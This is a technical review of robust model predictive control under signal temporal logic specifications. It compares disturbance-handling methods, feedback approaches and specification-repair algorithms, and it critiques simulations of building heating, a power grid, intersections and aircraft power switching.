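In the same year Farahani, Raman and Murray, in *Robust Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis*, tried three replacements for the loop, all of which always terminate. The first finds the worst disturbance in advance as a function of the inputs. The second draws 1,000 random disturbances and plans against all of them at once. The third replaces the search for the worst disturbance with its dual, a minimisation problem whose value is never below the worst case, so that planning and worst-case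 analysis become one minimisation. They report that the dual is exact if the disturbance is continuous, and pessimistic if it also has on-off parts.

They tested the methods on a damped spring whose position had to reach the range from 5 to 6 within three seconds.

| Method | Protects against | Computing time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning without disturbances | nothing unforeseen | 23.8 |
| CEGIS | every allowed disturbance, if the loop stops | 127.5 |
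| Dual | every allowed disturbance | 133.3 |
| Random sampling | disturbances with high probability | 5,627 |
| Worst case solved in advance | every allowed disturbance | 14,648 |

The last figure is for a horizon of four steps, while the standard setting was eight. The dual is the best of the three, since it takes about as long as CEGIS and is sure to finish. But the simulated motion lasted only about four seconds, so even the fastest of these methods was far too slow to control the spring in real time. All three also still look for one input sequence that works for all disturbances, so even an exact method would fail on the example above.

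In *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, Sadraddini and Belta (2015) eliminate the search for the worst disturbance when the system is linear and bounded disturbances add to its state. They first rewrite the formula without "not", reversing inequalities where necessary, so that raising the margin of any predicate can never lower the robustness of the formula. They then compute the lowest value each predicate could take at each future step and require the formula to be true when all of these lowest values occur together, which guarantees that it is true for every allowed disturbance. The resulting program is no harder to solve than one without disturbances.

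The method is conservative because those lowest values may never occur together. For example, "x(2) is at least 0, or x(2) is at most 1" is true for every value of x(2). In the system above, the lowest margins are S − 2 for the first part and −S − 1 for the second. The method requires one of these margins to be at least zero, so it rejects every S between −1 and 2, including the plan of doing nothing.

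Sadraddini and Belta also object that the 2015 algorithm fixes inputs before the controller has applied them, so later measurements can't change them. The notation allows that reading. The pseudo-code in the 2017 version starts each window at the current state, but the accompanying explanation and Raman's slides put the fixed inputs in the past. In Sadraddini and Belta's own scheme, only the history is fixed, and the solver can revise every input from the present on.

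Their controller is guaranteed to satisfy the formula as long as each program has a solution. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest violation. In their test, a system had to visit two regions at least once in every five steps. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the robust controller succeeded, while one that ignored the disturbances sometimes failed. Each program took less than 0.1 seconds to solve. With disturbances of up to 0.5 and a horizon of six steps, the controller found no robust plan, and shorter horizons gave better results.

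That result complicates the advice to plan far ahead. A longer horizon would have kept the car from hitting the wall. Under disturbances, though, a fixed plan has to allow for every disturbance that could occur along the way, and in the example above the uncertainty in x grows by 1 in each direction at every step. Building a feedback rule into the plan is a known way to keep the uncertainty from accumulating. Sadraddini and Belta mentioned this remedy but didn't investigate it, and they said that finding sets of states in which such a controller could remain indefinitely was an open problem for STL.

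### Agents with goals of their own

Treating another driver as an adversary is safe but often too pessimistic, since most drivers want to get somewhere, not cause a crash. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Uncontrollable Agents* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the other agent its own STL formula. The controller commits to a plan and announces it. The other agent then picks any response that satisfies its formula, and the plan has to succeed only against those responses. The set of responses depends on the plan, whereas the 2015 assumptions concerned only the disturbances.

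Cui and colleagues look for cooperative plans, which leave the other agent at least one way to reach its goal, and antagonistic plans, which leave it none. The antagonistic case assumes that an agent with no way to succeed will apply no input. They find both kinds of plan with the CEGIS loop and prove that any plan it returns meets the requirements. In one simulation, the controller steered one robot while two others had to stay within one unit of it and visit places of their own. The steered robot made detours so that the others could reach their goals, and these detours lowered its own margin. The computation took 11.4 seconds.

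This approach requires much more than a known range for the disturbance. The controller must know the other agent's formula, and the agent must know the plan and respond rationally. The antagonistic case looks especially fragile, because a driver who can't reach the destination usually keeps interfering with traffic. The plans are still open-loop, and Cui and colleagues leave feedback to future work.

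### Feedback policies

Two methods from 2026 produce feedback controllers, but both restrict what can be specified. *Disturbance Rejection Control under Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses control barrier functions. A barrier function is positive inside a permitted region, which here changes over time, and the controller continually picks an input that keeps the function from falling below zero. Picking the input requires solving only a small optimisation problem without integer variables. The method works in continuous time and requires the disturbance to be bounded, but the controller doesn't need the value of the bound.

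Peng and colleagues prove that their controller satisfies nested formulas, which most earlier barrier methods couldn't handle. However, their formulas can't contain "or", and they replace some of the other operators with stricter requirements. "φ until ψ" becomes "φ for the whole interval, and eventually ψ". In the tank example from the first section, the pressure would have to stay below 14 for both steps, even if the water level had already risen above 5 after one. This change can make a possible task impossible. Their model also places no limit on the size of the input, whereas the car in the earlier example failed because its braking was limited.

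Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications*, break a task into parts of the form "reach this region, avoid that one, and stay". Robust MPC steers the state to the target while keeping it out of the forbidden region under every possible disturbance. A separate local controller then keeps the state inside the target under any disturbance. This controller serves the same purpose as a terminal constraint in ordinary MPC, for which Raman and colleagues relied on a long horizon. The combined policy satisfies the specification with probability one, and it can react when the environment changes the task, for example when a robot is given a different target or a door closes in its way.

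The specifications are in LTL, so the robot must reach its target eventually but has no deadline. The method assumes a linear system with random disturbances that are bounded and independent from one step to the next. It also assumes that a local controller can hold the state within the target region.

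## What did the simulations show, and what do the guarantees leave out?

Raman and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a heated building, a power grid and a car at an intersection. They report no tests on a real machine.

### Heating a building

In 2014 Raman and colleagues modelled a building as an electrical circuit, in which rooms and walls store heat the way capacitors store charge. The controller replans every half hour and looks 12 hours (24 steps) ahead. The formula requires the temperature to be above a comfort limit whenever the room is occupied, and the controller knows the occupancy in advance. It picks the plan that meets this requirement with the smallest total input, which stands in for the energy bill.

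Building the program took 4.1 seconds and solving it took 0.15 seconds. The controller can build the program once and reuse it, so it needs only a fraction of a second of computing every half hour.

Like the deadline, the formula is undemanding. Because the occupancy is known, the "whenever" drops out, leaving a list of steps at which the temperature must be above the limit. These requirements are linear predicates joined by "and", so by the 2017 theorem they need no 0/1 variables. The study shows that the translation works inside MPC, but it doesn't test deadlines or nested operators.

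In 2015 Raman and colleagues controlled one of four rooms and treated the temperatures outdoors and in the neighbouring rooms as disturbances. The horizon was 12 half-hour steps. One controller assumed that the disturbances would match a reference forecast based on historical data, and another allowed for deviations of up to 3°F. The second controller started heating at step 4 instead of step 5 and kept the occupied room further above the comfort limit.

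For most steps, the CEGIS loop needed fewer than two rounds, so the first plan usually passed the check. Heating is an easy case for the loop because the coldest disturbance allowed is the worst one for every plan. Once that disturbance is on the list, no other disturbance can make the plan fail.

In both runs, the actual disturbance matched the reference exactly, so the less cautious controller had a perfect forecast. The comparison therefore shows only the drawbacks of caution. To show what it prevents, Raman and colleagues would have had to run both controllers against the coldest disturbance allowed. The assurance for that case comes from the 2015 theorem.

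The model has five state variables, which Raman and colleagues present as an advance on abstraction-based methods, which are usually limited to two or three. But those methods can produce a strategy that reacts to the disturbance, whereas the CEGIS loop searches for a fixed plan. Raman and colleagues also didn't run an abstraction-based method on the same building. They consider the length of the horizon the main obstacle to solving larger problems.

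### A power grid and an intersection

In 2017 Raman and colleagues added a power grid, which Raman, Maasoumy and Donzé had first studied in *Model predictive control from signal temporal logic specifications* (2014). If the mismatch between scheduled and actual generation in an area rises above 0.01, the formula requires it to fall back below that level within a set time. In simulation, the controller met deadlines of both 5 and 10 seconds, though the algorithm assumes an exact forecast of the disturbances.

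The intersection study of 2015 has two cars on crossing roads. The controlled car is at position y on its road and the other car is at position x on the other road, with both positions zero at the centre. The disturbance is the other car's acceleration, which the controller assumes will stay within 0.1 of a reference value. The formula is:

always (|y − x| < 2 ⇒ always[0,2] |v| < 0.1)

Here v is the speed of the controlled car. Whenever y and x differ by less than 2 m, the car must be almost stationary and remain so for two seconds. Otherwise, the objective function keeps its speed near 1 m/s. In the simulation, the controlled car stopped at 8 seconds, about 2.5 m short of the intersection, and drove on at around 16 seconds.

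The other car crossed at constant speed, although the plan allowed for it to speed up or slow down slightly. This run therefore doesn't test the controller against an adversarial disturbance either.

The bigger problem is the formula. Raman and colleagues wanted to prevent a collision, but the formula contains no condition that rules one out. It requires the controlled car to stop without specifying where. If the controlled car stops exactly at the centre while the other car is still more than 2 m away, and then stays there, the formula is true at every step, even when the other car drives into the controlled car. The formula also requires unnecessary stops. If the controlled car is 50 m short of the centre and the other car is 50 m past it, y and x are both −50, so their difference is zero and the controlled car must stand still.

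This mismatch also affects the published run. The other car approaches from the positive side, and the controlled car waits at about y = −2.5, so the difference is below 2 m only while the other car is between 0.5 and 4.5 m past the centre. The other car had therefore already crossed the controlled car's path by the time the formula required the controlled car to stand still.

### The model and the machine

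The mixed-integer program needs linear dynamics, but the heat equation in these papers is nonlinear. Air from the ventilation system adds heat at a rate proportional to m(Tₛ − T), where m is the air flow, Tₛ is the temperature of the supplied air and T is the room temperature. The controller chooses m, and T depends on the controller's earlier choices, so the equation multiplies two unknowns. In 2017 Raman and colleagues held Tₛ constant, but the product of m and T remained.

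None of the three papers explains how the heating model became linear. The 2014 and 2017 papers state that the method accepts any system whose constraints form a mixed-integer linear program, and the 2015 paper describes linear dynamics as a typical case. The model may have been linearized as in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, including Seshia, 2016), which replaces a nonlinear model with a linear approximation around the current state each time the controller replans.

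Such an approximation gets worse as the plan moves away from the current state. Suppose the room is at 66°F, the supplied air is at 86°F and the fan is off. In the approximation, the air is always 20 degrees warmer than the room. Once the room reaches 70°F, the real difference is 16 degrees, so the plan overestimates the heat delivered by 25 per cent. Replanning corrects the error at the next step, but the theorem applies to the linear model and doesn't cover this error.

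One remedy is to treat model error as a disturbance. The 2017 building model, which Raman and colleagues fitted to records from a library at Berkeley, has a disturbance term that includes sunlight and the heat generated indoors. The 2015 theorem would cover any error that stays within the assumed range, but somebody has to establish that range for the real building. In the 2015 study, the 3°F is how much the neighbouring and outdoor temperatures may vary, and Raman and colleagues don't relate it to the model's accuracy.

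### Repairing an impossible specification

Ghosh and colleagues deal with one kind of faulty specification, the kind that no controller can meet. Given one, a solver returns "infeasible" without identifying the part of the formula that caused the conflict.

Some solvers can also return an irreducibly inconsistent system, a set of constraints that can't all be met together but can be if any one is removed. Each STL constraint in the set comes from a predicate at a particular step, so the algorithm can trace the conflict back to the formula.

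To repair the formula, the algorithm gives each constraint from those predicates a slack, an amount by which the solution may violate the constraint. The solver then minimizes the total slack, and the algorithm changes each predicate's threshold by the largest slack it required at any step. If there is still no solution, the algorithm looks for the next conflict and repeats the process. The engineer can decide which predicates the algorithm may change, but the model of the machine stays fixed.

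The algorithm can also shorten time intervals. In one example, a car starts at rest, can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², and must always drive at at least 0.5 m/s. This is impossible at the start, so the repaired formula requires that speed only from 0.6 seconds onwards.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the repaired formula makes the program feasible, that the change is minimal, and that the algorithm finds a repair whenever the allowed changes include one. These guarantees cover only the program at the step where planning failed, so planning could fail again later. When the disturbance is adversarial, the guarantees also require the CEGIS loop to finish.

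| Task | Why planning failed | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing lanes | A car in the target lane would hit the controlled car | Raise the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54 |
| Turning left | The light turns red while the car waits in the intersection | Raise the acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9 and the speed limit from 1 to 2.42 |
| Rerouting aircraft power | The switches are too slow | Cut the maximum switch delay from 80 to 40 milliseconds, or allow an outage of 160 milliseconds instead of 100 |

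In the left-turn simulation, the algorithm could not change the traffic rules, so it raised the acceleration limit almost twelvefold, and the car then turns before the oncoming traffic arrives. If the old limit described what the engine and tyres can do, the new formula can be satisfied only in simulation. If the limit was there for comfort, the repair has replaced waiting with a much more aggressive turn. Planning failed 2.1 seconds into the drive, and diagnosis and replanning took 5 seconds, so the method is a tool for the design stage, as Ghosh and colleagues present it.

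The aircraft result is more useful. If the right-hand generator fails, the controller must connect an essential part of the network to the left-hand one. It has to confirm that one switch has opened before it closes another. Each switch can take 80 milliseconds, so the worst case is 160. The algorithm took 326 seconds to find this case and propose two repairs. An engineer can then choose between buying faster switches and accepting a longer outage.

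A repaired formula is achievable but may still be wrong. The controlled car, which starts at rest, has to reach 0.5 m/s only if the other car starts at 0.5 m/s or faster, and the other car starts at 0.55 m/s. If the engineer prefers to change the assumption, the algorithm raises the threshold to 0.56 m/s. This makes the assumption false, so the specification is true whatever the controlled car does. The change is vacuous, although Ghosh and colleagues write that their choice of allowed repairs rules out such changes. In another race, the algorithm makes the task possible by assuming that the other car's acceleration stays below about 1.2 instead of 2.

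*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) divides requirements into strict and negotiable ones and looks for the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable ones. Several solutions can share that minimum yet relax different requirements and lead to different behaviour, so minimality alone doesn't determine which repair to choose.

### Between the samples

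Raman and colleagues set aside what happens between samples, and another example from 2016 shows why that matters. Two cars start at rest on crossing roads, each 1 m from the centre of an intersection. The controlled car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the other accelerates at 2 m/s². The cars must never both be within 0.5 m of the centre at the same time.

The other car is in this zone from 0.71 to 1.22 seconds. The controlled car enters it by 0.82 seconds even at its lowest acceleration, and doesn't leave until 1.10 seconds even at its highest. Both cars must therefore be in the zone at the same time, so the specification can't be satisfied.

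The algorithm makes the repair by shrinking the zone. The controlled car now counts as inside only from 0.24 m before the centre, and the other car only until 0.43 m past it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars will not collide. But the program checks positions only every 0.2 seconds. If the controlled car accelerates at 1.5, it is 0.25 m short of the centre at 1.0 seconds, just outside the smaller zone. At 1.2 seconds the other car is 0.44 m past the centre, also just outside, so both samples pass.

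In between, at 1.05 seconds, both cars are inside the smaller zone, whichever permitted acceleration the controlled car uses. With the plan that passes the check, their centres come within 20 cm of each other, so real cars would crash. The alternative repair keeps the original zone and lowers the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68, but the cars are still in the zone together for about a hundredth of a second. A minimum of 0.66 would have avoided this.

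A safety margin can extend the guarantee to the times between samples if the engineer knows how fast the signal can change. For example, if a room's temperature can't fall by more than 1 degree between samples, a room that is more than 1 degree above its lower limit at every sample never falls below that limit. The robustness encoding can enforce such a margin.

Other methods drop the fixed samples. Jouve-Genty and colleagues let the solver set where each time interval begins and ends, and their constraints apply to the whole interval. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) replaces the program over time steps with an inequality between matrices and vectors, so the computation needed to evaluate it doesn't grow with the horizon.

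### Checking what a formula means

A solver can't detect that a feasible formula is the wrong one, so somebody has to check it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. Their answers were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. This bias is dangerous because the check is meant to catch invalid specifications.

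Language models can help write the formulas. In the tests reported in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they often produced a correct formula within a few attempts if the requirement had a clear condition and response. They did worse on requirements about permission or exclusion, and on one requirement they often wrote the "if-then" in the wrong direction. Those formulas were in LTL, so the models didn't have to get durations right. In the intersection formula, a reversed "if-then" would mean that whenever the controlled car stops for two seconds, the other car must be close, so a controlled car that never stops would satisfy the formula.

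Examples may be easier to judge than formulas. Jouve-Genty and colleagues built a tool that generates several very different runs that all satisfy a formula, so an engineer can see what the formula permits. In one version, the solver looks for a run whose values are as far as possible from those of the earlier runs. For three formulas about near collisions, eight solutions directly from Gurobi were identical, while this version found eight different ones in less than a minute. It was much slower on scenarios from an international standard for testing automated vehicles, most of which took about 40 minutes. For the intersection formula, such a tool could find the run in which the controlled car waits in the centre while the other car drives into it.
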